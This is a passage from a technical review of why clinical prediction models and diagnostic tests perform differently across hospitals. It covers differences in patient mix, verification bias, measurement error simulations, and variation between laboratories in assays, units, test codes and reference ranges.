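The C-statistic would also fall from 0.76 to 0.64 if s stayed at 1 and the calibration slope dropped to 0.5, so it cannot show on its own whether the patients or the model's weights caused the fall. Statisticians have developed measures that separate the two causes.

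Riley and colleagues calculated the C-statistic of QRISK2, which predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk, in each of 364 general practices. The average was 0.83, and the 95% prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88. By the formula above, which only approximates a model of this kind, a perfectly calibrated model would cover that range if the spread, s, went from 1.0 in one practice to 1.7 in another. A practice with patients of all ages could easily have a wider spread of cardiovascular risk than one in a retirement town, but the data do not show how much of the variation in the C-statistic came from such differences.

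### Prognosis and diagnosis

van Amsterdam proved when each kind of accuracy should survive a change in patient mix. Discrimination depends only on P(X | Y), the distribution of the inputs among patients with and without the outcome. Calibration depends on P(Y | X). Since a change in how common the causes are alters only one of these, two results follow:

- **Predicting an effect from its causes**, as in most prognosis. P(Y | X) stays the same, so a perfectly calibrated model remains perfectly calibrated, but its C-statistic usually changes.
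- **Predicting a cause from its effects**, as in much diagnosis. P(X | Y) stays the same, and so do the C-statistic and the sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, but calibration changes.

The first result holds only if the original data included every kind of patient seen at the new site and the model was perfectly calibrated for each kind. If a model overestimates risk only in the very old, its average error will grow at a hospital with more of them. Neither result holds if the inputs and the outcome share a cause that varies between sites. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so a change in how many people smoke alters both P(X | Y) and P(Y | X).

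A simulation of screening, general practice and hospital settings illustrates the results. In the diagnostic version, the disease affects 20% of people at screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital, and a single finding is on average one standard deviation higher in people who have it. The C-statistic is 0.76 in every setting, but a model trained on the screening population predicts a 20% risk for a hospital patient whose true risk is 50%. In the prognostic version, patients with the same inputs have the same risk in every setting. The C-statistic for the true risks is about 0.70 at screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. The average risk is one third in both general practice and hospital, so the difference between their C-statistics comes entirely from the narrower spread of risks in hospital.

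Van Amsterdam then looked for the pattern in 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The test measured the change in C-statistic at each validation as a proportion of the original C-statistic's distance above 0.5. The variance of these changes was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic, and the two groups of studies may have differed in size, which also affects how much a C-statistic varies. The data included no measures of calibration, so the prediction about calibration remains untested.

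If the theory is right, some validation results should be interpreted differently. A lower C-statistic for a prognostic model at a new hospital may only mean that the patients there are more alike, and refitting the model might not help. If neither discrimination nor calibration changes, the two sites probably had similar patients, so the result is less reassuring than it seems. A change in only one of the two measures is better evidence that the model can withstand a change of site.

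### Accuracy and the frequency of disease

The diagnostic result does not hold if one hospital's cases are more severe than another's. Under van Amsterdam's assumptions, a test's accuracy should not vary with the prevalence of the disease. Studies comparing the two have found that it does, which suggests that such differences in severity are common.

The largest comparison, from 2023, covered 6,909 accuracy studies in 92 Cochrane systematic reviews and excluded case-control designs. The researchers grouped studies of the same question and divided each group into quarters by prevalence. The odds that a test detected the disease in a patient who had it were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest (1.37 to 1.58). The odds of a correct negative result in a patient without the disease were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). At these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90%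 specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest. An earlier review of 23 pooled analyses, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a significant association between prevalence and accuracy in about one in three, with specificity falling by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence.

This matches the direction in Usher-Smith and colleagues' first simulation, but severity is not the only explanation. *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence in a Big Data study*, a letter about the 2023 analysis, objects that the data points come from different tests and diseases, and that a low-prevalence setting requires very high specificity. The first objection has limited force, since the quarters came from within each group of similar studies. The second is harder to dismiss, because doctors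 may use a stricter cut-off where a disease is rare to avoid many false alarms, which raises specificity and lowers sensitivity even if the patients are equally ill. In studies of CT scans for clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Either sicker patients or radiologists who were readier to report a clot could produce that pattern.

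Errors in the reference test can also make a test's measured accuracy differ between hospitals. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals. Researchers evaluate it against a reference test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly labels 5% of other patients as having the disease, and the two tests make their errors independently. At the first hospital, where 10% of patients have the disease, the test appears to have 63% sensitivity and 89% specificity. At the second, where 50% have it, the test appears to have 86% sensitivity and 82% specificity. Sensitivity appears so low at the first hospital because a third of the patients whom the reference test labels as cases there do not have the disease.

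Errors shared by a test and its reference standard have the opposite effect, making the test look better than it is. Kohn and colleagues describe 212 patients with a severe cough, of whom 27 had whooping cough. A genetic test was positive in 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture was positive in eight, and the genetic test found five of those, so its apparent sensitivity was 63% when culture was the reference standard.

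### Verification bias

Often only some patients get the definitive test, because it is expensive, invasive or risky. Verification bias occurs when the result of the test under study affects who gets the definitive test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the test under study is positive in 80 of them and negative in 810 of the other 900. Every patient with a positive result gets the definitive test, but hospitals differ in how many patients with negative results get it, and each hospital calculates accuracy only from patients who had the definitive test.

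| Negative results checked | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 90% |
| Half | 89% | 82% |
| One in ten | 98% | 47% |

The patients, the test and the diagnostic odds ratio (36) are the same in every row. The constant odds ratio may explain why large study-design comparisons that rely on this ratio have found no consistent effect of incomplete verification.

Kohn and colleagues give an extreme case, a study of 1,366 children who all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without. Children without this pain rarely had surgery, so they rarely entered the study, which made the pain appear useless for diagnosis.

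A model trained on hospital records has the same problem if a patient counts as having a disease only after a scan or biopsy. In the example above, the probability of disease is 47% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one in every row. A model trained on the checked patients would therefore remain calibrated if the decision to check depended only on the model's inputs, but it usually depends on other things too. A doctor who orders a scan despite a negative result has often noticed something that is not in the record, and patients chosen this way are more likely to be ill than others with the same inputs.

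Following up patients who did not have the reference test, instead of excluding them, helps, but it can introduce a second error if follow-up and the reference test sometimes disagree. In a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries, all 647 who could not straighten the arm had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray, which showed two fractures. The other 253 had only later follow-up, and three of them had problems. Kohn and colleagues calculate that if fractures were as common in those 253 as in the 58, about six more would have shown on an X-ray but healed unnoticed. The number of fractures missed by the arm-straightening test would then rise from five to about eleven.

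An accuracy study with one positive and one negative category yields only three independent proportions: prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Differences in these proportions between two hospitals can come from the severity of disease, patients' other illnesses, the cut-off, errors in the reference test or the choice of which patients receive that test, and several of these can change all three proportions at once. Separating these causes requires more data, such as the symptoms that Lachs's doctors recorded beforehand and a definitive test for every patient. Few researchers have tried to do this, and only 14 of the 92 Cochrane reviews discussed the patient spectrum as a possible influence on accuracy, while only seven compared results by prevalence.

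## Measurement differences: error theory and simulations

Two hospitals with identical patients can still give a model different inputs, because their laboratories measure differently. Statisticians have long studied how an imprecise input affects a regression. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) used this measurement error theory to work out how a prediction model is affected when measurements differ between the hospital that built it and the hospital that uses it.

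### Constants, multiples and noise

The theory compares a more exact way of measuring something, X, with a more practical one, W:

W = ψ + θX + ε

Here ψ is a constant added to every result, θ multiplies every result, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². X is the more precise of the two measurements and need not be the true value, which hospitals can seldom obtain.

A constant difference appears when, for example, a hospital switches to another manufacturer's glucose monitor that reads 5 mg/dL higher at every level. A multiple appears if the solution a laboratory uses to calibrate its creatinine machine is weaker than its label states, so that every result is 10% too high. Noise is the variation between repeated readings of the same patient. Van Calster and colleagues include variation within a single assay (a laboratory's procedure for measuring a substance) and variation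 within the patient, such as daily rhythms. Cortisol peaks in the morning, so its values will be noisier at a hospital that draws blood at all hours than at one that always draws it at 8 a.m.

All three can also differ between patients who have the outcome and patients who don't, which statisticians call differential error. For example, lactate keeps rising in an untreated blood tube until it is tested. If nurses rush the samples of patients who look very ill and leave the others waiting, the survivors' readings will be too high and the dying patients' readings about right. Luijken and colleagues note that doctors who start using a prediction model may create such a difference themselves. Once they know that body weight matters, they may weigh the patients who worry them and ask the others for their weight.

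### One input with added noise

The effect of noise is easiest to see in a model with one normally distributed input. Suppose that at the hospital that builds the model, the input averages 1 in patients with the outcome and 0 in the others, with a variance of 1 in each group. As in the example for patient mix, the correct weight is the gap between the averages divided by the variance, which is 1, and the C-statistic is Φ(1 / √(1 + 1)) = 0.76.

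A second hospital has the same kinds of patients, but its machine adds noise with a variance of 1. The two averages stay where they were, because noise pushes readings up as often as down. The variance in each group rises to 2, so

C = Φ(1 / √(2 + 2)) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69

The correct weight is now 1/2, but the model still uses 1, so the calibration slope is 0.5. The predictions are too extreme because an unusually high reading on a noisy machine is partly due to random error, and the exact method would on average have given a value closer to the mean.

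Noise causes the same kind of shrinkage in the slope of a linear regression. The shrinkage factor, called the reliability ratio, is the variance of the exact values divided by the variance of the noisy ones (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026, *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*). Within each group of patients in the example, it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5.

If the hospital with the noisy machine had built the model, the weight would be 0.5. At the hospital with the exact machine, the C-statistic would rise from 0.69 to 0.76 and the calibration slope would be 2. Anyone who checked only discrimination would conclude that the model worked better at the second hospital, and would miss that its predicted risks were too close to the average.

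A constant difference of ψ shifts every patient's linear predictor by the same amount, the weight times ψ, so the intercept changes but the ranking and calibration slope don't. In the two-value model for severe infections, a creatinine method that reads 0.2 mg/dL high gives an intercept of 0.8 × −0.2 = −0.16. In a one-input model, multiplying every measurement by θ without adding noise also preserves the ranking but changes the slope to 1/θ, so a method that reads 10% high gives a slope of 0.91.

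Differential error can raise or lower discrimination. If leaving tubes waiting adds 0.3 to the readings of patients without the outcome, the gap between the groups shrinks to 0.7 and the C-statistic falls to 0.69, as it did with the noisy machine. If the delay affects only patients with the outcome, the C-statistic rises to 0.82, although the readings contain no more information about their illness.

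Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, derived a similar formula for the C-statistic and illustrated it with data from patients with a suspected clot in a leg vein. One input was D-dimer, a fragment left in the blood when the body breaks down a clot. More noise in the D-dimer measurement lowered the expected C-statistic, but a constant error had no effect if it was the same in patients with and without a clot. The more complicated the differences between two hospitals' methods, the harder it was to predict whether discrimination would rise or fall.

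### Simulated hospitals

The formulas don't account for chance, so Luijken and colleagues also simulated hospitals of realistic size. In the one-input version, each standard-deviation increase in X quadrupled the odds of the outcome, and about half the patients had the outcome. They built each model on 2,000 patients and tested it on another 2,000, repeating the test 10,000 times. At both sites, the noise had a standard deviation half, equal to or twice that of X. Varying the constants and multiples as well, and adding models with two inputs, gave 432 scenarios.

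The table shows average results for the one-input model when the two sites differed only in measurement noise. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.25.

| Model built on | Model used on | C-statistic | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
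| Precise data | Precise data | 0.745 | 1.00 | 0.204 |
| Precise data | Noisy data | 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.257 |
| Noisy data | Noisy data | 0.655 | 1.00 | 0.230 |
| Noisy data | Precise data | 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.220 |

A model built on precise data and applied to noisy data had a Brier score of 0.257, slightly worse than giving everyone a risk of 50%. A model built on the noisy data ranked patients no better, but its slope was 1 and its Brier score was 0.230. About half of the rise in the Brier score from 0.204 to 0.257 therefore came from the noise itself, which refitting cannot remove. The rest came from using weights fitted to data from a different machine.

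In the opposite direction, discrimination and the Brier score both improved, but the calibration slope was above 3, so the predicted risks were much too close to the average. Refitting the model to the precise data would have lowered the Brier score from 0.220 to 0.204.

These figures are averages over three pairs of noise levels. The one-input formula reproduces them closely and gives the slope for each pair. The slope is about 0.57 when the noise grows from half the spread of X to the full spread, 0.37 when it grows from the full spread to twice the spread, and 0.21 when it grows from half the spread to twice the spread.

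When a model moved from precise to noisy data, adding a constant of 0.25 (a quarter of a standard deviation) to the input at the second site did not change the C-statistic (0.655) or the calibration slope (0.38). It moved the calibration intercept from about 0 to −0.22, so the true odds were 20% lower than predicted. When a model moved from noisy to precise data, the intercept was only −0.08, because a model built on noisy data gives the input less weight.

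The results for multiples are harder to interpret. When both sites had the same noise but the second site's readings responded twice as strongly to X, the C-statistic rose from 0.700 to 0.753. It rose because the simulation doubled X but not the noise, whereas a real machine that reads double would probably double its noise as well. The average calibration slope, 0.955, was close to the ideal value of 1 only because errors in opposite directions averaged out. By the formula, the slope was about 0.62 with little noise, 0.88 with moderate noise and 1.36 with heavy noise.

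Luijken and colleagues also simulated differential noise, in which patients with the outcome had noisier readings than other patients. When this noise was present only at the first site, the C-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.707 and the slope was 1.86. When it was present only at the second site, the C-statistic fell from 0.706 to 0.655 and the slope was 0.55.

### Why error that is the same everywhere does less harm

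Measurement error lowers a prediction model's discrimination wherever it occurs, but miscalibration comes from a difference in error between sites. Researchers have often assumed that measurement error doesn't matter for prediction, because a model doesn't need an unbiased estimate of each factor's effect, as a study of what causes a disease does. It only needs its inputs to go on predicting the outcome as they did before. Khudyakov and colleagues showed in 2015 that measurement error doesn't affect a model's calibration in the data used to develop it. Luijken and colleagues found the same in simulations with a million patients. When they refitted models to increasingly noisy data, discrimination fell but the calibration slope stayed at 1. When they kept the model and changed only the measurements, the slope moved away from 1, even though the patients were the same.

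Very careful measurement can therefore make a model worse in practice. Researchers may average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy clinic takes one. A model built on the averages will give the clinic risks that are too extreme, so its calibration slope will be below 1. Statisticians usually take this as a sign of overfitting, but in the simulations a slope of 0.38 arose from a model with a single input and 2,000 patients, where overfitting is negligible. Testing a model on clinical trial data can make it look too accurate, because trials tend to measure precisely, which raises the C-statistic. Luijken and colleagues recommend building and testing a model on measurements made the same way as in the clinics that will use it.

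Noise can also hide differences in patient mix. Suppose a second hospital's patients are more alike, with a variance of 0.5 in each group instead of 1, and its machine adds noise with a variance of 0.5. The readings then have a variance of 1 at both hospitals, so the patients would look equally varied in the records.

Pooling records from many hospitals does not avoid the problem. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for studies that pool data in this way, lists unequal measurement error as one reason why an input's weight differs between centres. A single weight for all centres may therefore fit none of them exactly.

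### Realistic errors and larger models

The noise in the simulations was large, with a standard deviation at least half that of the patients' own values. In the one-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1 would lower the C-statistic only from 0.760 to 0.756 and give a slope of 0.96.

Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, took error sizes from published comparisons instead. They tested a model that uses age, body mass index (BMI), triglycerides and fasting glucose to predict type 2 diabetes within six years. Their data covered 15,464 people from a Japanese hospital's check-up programme, where staff had apparently measured height and weight, and they asked what would happen if clinics used self-reported values. Studies of self-reported BMI suggested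 that self-reporting multiplies BMI by 0.9 to 1, adds a constant between −1 and 0, and adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 BMI units.

Discrimination hardly changed. Calibration worsened as the differences grew, and in extreme cases the predicted risks were about 1.5 times the observed ones. Because the average predicted risk was around 1%, this would probably not change what doctors did. Calibration had been worse when the model was first tested at that hospital, before any change in BMI. Only 47 people developed diabetes for every 100 it predicted, so the researchers had to recalibrate it before they could study BMI.

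Measurement errors of realistic size also had little effect on discrimination in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, which describes a seven-protein test for early pancreatic cancer. The developers altered their test data 100 times, by amounts that matched the variation in their protein readings, and the C-statistic stayed between 0.962 and 0.971. Because that variation came from their own assay, the result does not show how the test would perform in a laboratory whose readings were all 20% higher. The C-statistic also does not detect miscalibration.

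Most clinical models have several inputs, which can reduce the effect of an error in one of them. A model with two independent inputs, each as informative as the one in the earlier example, has a C-statistic of 0.84. Noise with a variance of 1 in one input lowers this to 0.79 and gives a slope of 0.67, a smaller loss than in the one-input model. Shrinking both weights by a third would correct the slope but leave the C-statistic at 0.79. Refitting would halve only the noisy input's weight and raise the C-statistic to 0.81. With two inputs, a multiplicative error also affects the ranking, because an input that reads double gets too much weight relative to the other.

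Luijken and colleagues' simulations of two inputs are consistent with this. Models did better when one input was measured the same way at both sites than when neither was, and the correlation between the inputs made little difference. But a model built on hospital records may have dozens of inputs, and their errors may be linked. For example, intravenous fluid that gets into a blood sample dilutes many substances at once. In 2022 Luijken and colleagues listed linked errors in several inputs among the problems that still needed study.

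The simulations also don't cover models built from decision trees, which split patients at thresholds. Suppose a tree gives a risk of 10% when lactate is below 2.0 and 25% when it is higher. If a new machine reads 0.2 too high, patients with a lactate between 1.8 and 2.0 jump to 25% and everyone else keeps the same risk. This constant error changes how the model ranks patients, which could not happen in a logistic regression without interactions between inputs. Models that add up many trees have many small steps, so the jumps are usually smaller, but a constant error can still change the C-statistic.

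McCoy and colleagues found relatively little work on measurement error in such models. They cite a 2021 study in which noisy inputs distorted the predictions of random forests, which average many trees, and their rankings of input importance. *Impact of Medical Data Imprecision on Learning Results* (2020) reports that earlier research on neural networks had mostly examined noise in training data, and that it was unclear how imprecise laboratory results would affect the predictions of an already trained network.

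## Laboratory comparisons: assays, units and reference ranges

Most of the simulations in the previous section used assumed differences between two hospitals' measurements. Laboratory scientists have measured the actual differences, usually to meet accreditation rules or before replacing an analyser. They do this in two ways. In external quality assessment, an organizer sends portions of one sample to many laboratories and compares the results. In a method comparison, one laboratory runs leftover blood from the same patients on two analysers.

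A method comparison gives the average difference between two methods and the limits of agreement, the interval that contains about 95% of the differences in single patients. Even if the average difference is close to zero, wide limits usually point to noise, which a constant or multiplier can't correct.

### Albumin and creatinine

Albumin, the main protein in blood plasma, has a healthy level of around 40 g/L and falls in liver disease, kidney disease and many severe illnesses. Most laboratories measure it by adding a dye, bromocresol green or bromocresol purple, and reading the change in colour. Others use antibodies that bind to albumin. The green dye also binds some other proteins, so it tends to overestimate albumin. Luu, in *Laboratory Data as a Potential Source of Bias in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, describes comparisons in which green-dye results averaged 1.5% to 13.9% higher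 than antibody results, with larger gaps in patients whose albumin was low. The gap in individual patients ranged from 0.2 to 11 g/L, so no fixed correction would work.

A gap of this size can change treatment. Guidelines advise anticoagulants for patients with nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder, when their albumin falls below 25 g/L. Luu cites a calculation that relying on the green dye could leave 21% to 59% of patients with one form of the disorder without the anticoagulants they should get.

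A single hospital can also change methods. The transplant centre in *Pre-Transplant Hypoalbuminemia Is Not Associated With Early Key Outcomes* switched its albumin assay from green dye to purple in 2008. When its laboratory tested the same patients' samples with both, the purple results averaged 0.56 g/dL lower, so a patient who measured 4.0 g/dL with green would have measured about 3.4 with purple. The laboratory adjusted its reference range to match, but a model trained on albumin values from before 2008 would have scored later patients as sicker.

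Sending one sample to many laboratories can give a misleading comparison, because processed control material does not always react the way fresh human blood does. Laboratories using the purple dye reported albumin 60% lower than the others in a Spanish scheme that used bovine material, but only 6% lower in another Spanish scheme that used human material. *Compliance to specifications in an external quality assurance program* suggests that the difference in material explains the gap.

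Laboratories measure creatinine with either the Jaffe reaction, in which creatinine turns orange in an alkaline picrate solution, or enzymes that act on creatinine more specifically. Glucose, proteins, ketones, bilirubin and some drugs interfere with the Jaffe reaction, but it is cheaper than the enzymatic method and still accounts for about 57% of creatinine measurements in Europe.

Preda, Oprea and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of creatinine measurement methods on eGFR and GFR category assignment*, compared the Jaffe and enzymatic methods on samples from 427 patients over 40 at a Romanian hospital. Jaffe results were only 1.7% higher on average, but the limits of agreement for individual patients were 8% below and 12% above the enzymatic result. At a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, 12% is 0.18 mg/dL, close to the 0.2 mg/dL increase that raised the predicted risk from 21% to 24% in the two-value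 model. Changing the method moved about one patient in ten to a different category of kidney function.

Those figures probably understate the differences between hospitals, because both methods ran on the same analyser and the researchers excluded samples discoloured by haemoglobin, bilirubin or fat, which can interfere with the Jaffe reaction. Older comparisons across many laboratories are less reassuring. Results still differed substantially between Dutch laboratories in 2009, soon after an international effort to restandardize creatinine, and *Clinical evaluation of analytical variations in serum creatinine measurements* attributes most of the variation to Jaffe methods. *Routine serum creatinine measurements*, a comparison of laboratories in Flanders, found the worst errors at low concentrations, which are typical of people with little muscle. Two of those laboratories reported creatinine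 only to the nearest 0.1 mg/dL, so rounding alone could turn 0.65 into 0.7, an increase of 8%.

### Clotting time and the INR

The prothrombin time (PT) is the number of seconds plasma takes to clot after a laboratory adds a reagent called thromboplastin. Reagents differ in strength. Optical analysers detect the clot by the change in light passing through the sample, while mechanical analysers detect it by the change in the sample's thickness. In *Numerical and Interpretive Comparability of Optical and Mechanical Coagulation Analyzers*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same plasma on one analyser of each kind at a hospital in Shenzhen. The mechanical analyser, made by Stago, gave PTs 15.6% longer on average than the optical one, made by Werfen.

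Laboratories correct for this with the international normalized ratio (INR):

INR = (patient's PT / mean normal PT)^ISI

The mean normal PT comes from healthy people tested on the same system, and the ISI is a measure of the reagent's sensitivity. For example, if a laboratory has a mean normal PT of 12 seconds and an ISI of 1.0, a patient whose sample clots in 24 seconds has an INR of 2.0. At another laboratory, with a mean normal PT of 13.5 seconds and an ISI of 1.36, the same patient's sample might clot in 22.5 seconds. The ratio is 1.67, which raised to the power of 1.36 again gives an INR of 2.0. In the Shenzhen samples, converting to INR cut the average gap between the analysers from 15.6% to 1.1%.

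How well the INR corrects for differences between reagents depends on why a patient's blood clots slowly. The World Health Organization introduced the INR in 1983 for patients taking drugs such as warfarin, which lower several clotting factors together. Liver disease lowers them in different proportions, and reagents respond differently to the mixture. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps between reagents of up to about 0.7 INR units in patients with chronic liver disease.

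This affects the MELD score, a widely used model that estimates the risk of death in advanced liver disease and helps decide who gets a transplant first. Its original formula includes 11.2 × ln(INR), so a patient with an INR of 1.5 at one laboratory and 2.2 at another would score 4.3 points higher at the second. INR results are least comparable between laboratories in patients with advanced liver disease, the group the score was designed for.

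### Troponin and D-dimer

Troponin leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* (Luu, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) compared a university hospital in Nebraska with a children's hospital in Dallas. For each hospital's analyser, it used the average result reported by laboratories with that analyser on the same quality-control specimen. High-sensitivity troponin I was 14 pg/mL on the Nebraska analyser and 44.1 pg/mL on the Dallas one. The upper limits of normal were 21 and 45 pg/mL, so both results were normal. A Nebraska doctor who judged the Dallas result by the local limit would suspect a heart attack.

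The gap was much smaller for the routine metabolic panel, which includes albumin and creatinine, because manufacturers calibrate those tests to shared reference materials. Preda and colleagues likewise found a small average difference for creatinine. But many tests lack such agreement. According to Luu's review, an international body that tracks the comparability of laboratory tests lists 143 substances and rates the agreement as adequate for 70 of them.

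D-dimer is among the hardest tests to standardize. Clots break down into fragments of many sizes, and each manufacturer's antibodies recognize a different selection of them, so no single fragment can serve as the standard. Dündar, Özbek Kurtul and colleagues (2026), in *Method Comparison of Three Automated D-Dimer Assays*, tested plasma from 81 patients on three analysers in routine use at an Istanbul hospital. Results from the Tokra analyser averaged 65% of those from the Sysmex. For 21 patients (26%), the three analysers gave results on different sides of 500 ng/mL, the usual cut-off for ruling out a clot.

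Calibration would not remove all of this disagreement. Results from the Sysmex and the third analyser, the VIDAS, differed by only 2% on average, yet for 10 of the 81 patients they fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. Nobody knows which results were right, because there is no reference method and the researchers had no scans to show who had a clot.

### Units

Laboratories also report D-dimer in two kinds of unit. Fibrinogen-equivalent units (FEU) express the amount as the weight of the original clotting protein, and D-dimer units (DDU) as the weight of the fragment. A result in FEU is about twice the same result in DDU, so 1.0 mg/L FEU is roughly 0.5 mg/L DDU. Both are also reported with different mass and volume units, and *D-dimer Testing in Pulmonary Embolism with a Focus on Potential Pitfalls* lists seven combinations, from ng/mL to g/dL. *Standardization of D‐dimer reporting in the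 COVID‐19 era* proposes using only FEU. But *National recommendations for blood collection, processing, performance and reporting of results*, a Croatian guideline, notes that the leaflets with some test kits do not state which kind of unit the kit uses.

One risk score for blood clots in patients with COVID-19 grouped them by D-dimer into below 0.5, 0.5 to 2.0, and above 2.0 μg/mL. In a letter about the score, *How to use and report data on D‐dimer testing*, Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2022) objected that such cut-offs mean little when hospitals use different units. A patient with 0.4 μg/mL DDU has about 0.8 μg/mL FEU, and so would fall in the lowest group at a hospital that reports DDU and the middle group at one that reports FEU.

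Large errors in units are easier to catch than small ones. Creatinine in μmol/L is 88 times the value in mg/dL, so a creatinine of 133 in a column of values near 1 is plainly in the wrong unit, but a twofold error in D-dimer looks like ordinary variation between patients. Some countries report haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as a percentage and others in mmol/mol, and converting between them requires a constant as well as a multiplier.

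Spelling differences that people overlook can also make software treat one unit as several. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* reports that, in German university hospitals, the same unit appeared as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL⁻¹", and some hospitals wrote "ml" where others wrote "mL". A program that matches only one spelling will discard or misread the others unless someone has listed them all.

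### Specimens and bedside devices

How a blood sample is handled before the test can matter more with one method than another. Laboratories collect blood for clotting tests in tubes containing citrate, which stops it from clotting in the tube. If a patient's blood has an unusually high proportion of red cells, there is too much citrate for the remaining plasma, and the measured clotting time is too long. Zou and colleagues describe a study of whether reducing the citrate for such patients helps. With a reagent made from rabbit brain, the median INR was 2.51 with the adjustment and 3.45 without it. With a recombinant reagent, it was 2.25 with the adjustment and 2.22 without it. Skipping the adjustment would therefore be harmless or serious depending on the hospital's reagent.

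Bedside devices usually test a drop of whole blood, whereas central laboratories spin the sample and test the plasma. For INR, the two methods agree acceptably in the usual treatment range but differ more at higher values and in patients with liver disease. Under guidance on checking the devices, a difference of about 0.5 INR units in a single patient is acceptable. In a hospital that relies on bedside testing in its emergency department, the first INR of an admission may come from a bedside device and the second from the central laboratory.

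Differences in results can come from the measuring device rather than the blood. Luu's review found that none of three home finger-prick kits for haemoglobin A1c got at least 90% of results within 5% of a reference laboratory's result on blood from a vein. Finger-prick samples sent to central laboratories gave results comparable to those from veins, so Luu attributes the inaccuracy to the home devices. In a simulation cited in the review, less reliable blood glucose readings made it harder to classify a patient's current state, and much harder still to judge whether a change between two readings was real. Models that use trends, such as a rise in creatinine over two days, are therefore likely to be more affected by a change of instrument than models that use a single value.

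### Codes for laboratory tests

LOINC codes are supposed to let software recognize the same test at different hospitals. A code specifies the substance, the type of quantity, the timing, the specimen, the scale and sometimes the method. *Encoding laboratory testing data* compares the codes that five US medical centres used with those that the tests' manufacturers recommended. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%). A larger analysis, cited by Luu, found 95.4% of codes accurate, but it covered only numerical tests at two of the more than 60 members of a research network. The two figures also measure different things, because a hospital's code may differ from the manufacturer's and still describe the test acceptably.

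Three of six tests had mismatched codes between Nebraska and Dallas. Dallas had filed its high-sensitivity troponin under the code for ordinary troponin, and Nebraska was using a retired code for haemoglobin A1c and a whole-blood code for a clotting test done on plasma. In the German hospitals, creatinine alone has many possible codes, so researchers had to check each centre's list before an analysis. Otherwise, patients who had been tested would appear to have no result.

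A correct code does not guarantee comparable numbers. Both hospitals used the same, correct LOINC code for D-dimer, but the result was 279 ng/mL on the Nebraska analyser and 368 ng/mL on the Dallas one. LOINC codes do not specify the instrument. Each hospital's laboratory system recorded the method, but neither hospital's patient record displayed it, although one screen had an empty field for it. *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine* (Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues) asks developers to state the analyser, reagent, unit and code for every laboratory input, and notes that published studies rarely do. If a hospital's research database comes from the patient record, developers may have no way to find out which method was used.

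### How laboratories set reference ranges

A reference range usually runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of results in a healthy group, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. A laboratory can set its own range by the direct method, recruiting healthy volunteers, usually at least 120 for each group with a separate range. *Calculation of reference intervals using an indirect approach from laboratory database* describes the indirect method, in which the laboratory estimates healthy people's results from a large store of patients' results.

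Both methods take work, and most laboratories borrow a range instead. *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China* reports that only 12.2% of laboratories in China used ranges they had set or checked themselves. In a Croatian survey, *The concurrence of the current postanalytical phase management with the national recommendations*, 91 of 115 laboratories (79%) used the manufacturer's range when there was no national one. Borrowed ranges may not fit. *Sources of variation and establishment of Russian reference intervals* reports that, for most chemistry tests, the ranges found in 793 healthy volunteers from three Russian cities differed greatly from those in the manufacturers' leaflets.

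A laboratory that borrows a reference range should check it on 20 healthy local people and accept it if at least 18 have results inside. This is a weak test. A range that would label 10% of healthy local people abnormal, twice as many as intended, has a 68% chance of passing, or 90% if the laboratory tries again with another 20 people after a failure. The check also can't detect a range that is too wide, because everybody will be inside it.

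Verification does catch gross errors. In *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia*, Friščić, Burazer and colleagues (2026) checked the national ranges, first published in 2004, at a Zagreb hospital. Most passed. But for alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme from the liver and bones, only 10 of 20 healthy women under 50 were inside the range, and only 11 of 20 in a second group. About half of healthy women under 50 would have had a "low" result. The range for total calcium also failed, and the hospital replaced both with international ranges.

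### Why ranges differ, and what hospitals have done about it

Two laboratories with the same analyser may use different reference ranges because they copied them from different leaflets or from sources from different decades, because they studied different healthy groups, or because only one has separate ranges for men and women. *D-Dimer in Acute Mesenteric Venous Thrombosis*, an international study, lists the D-dimer test used at each participating hospital. Two hospitals in Estonia and one in Malaysia used the same Stago test, but the upper limit was 0.5 mg/L in Estonia and 0.45 mg/L in Malaysia.

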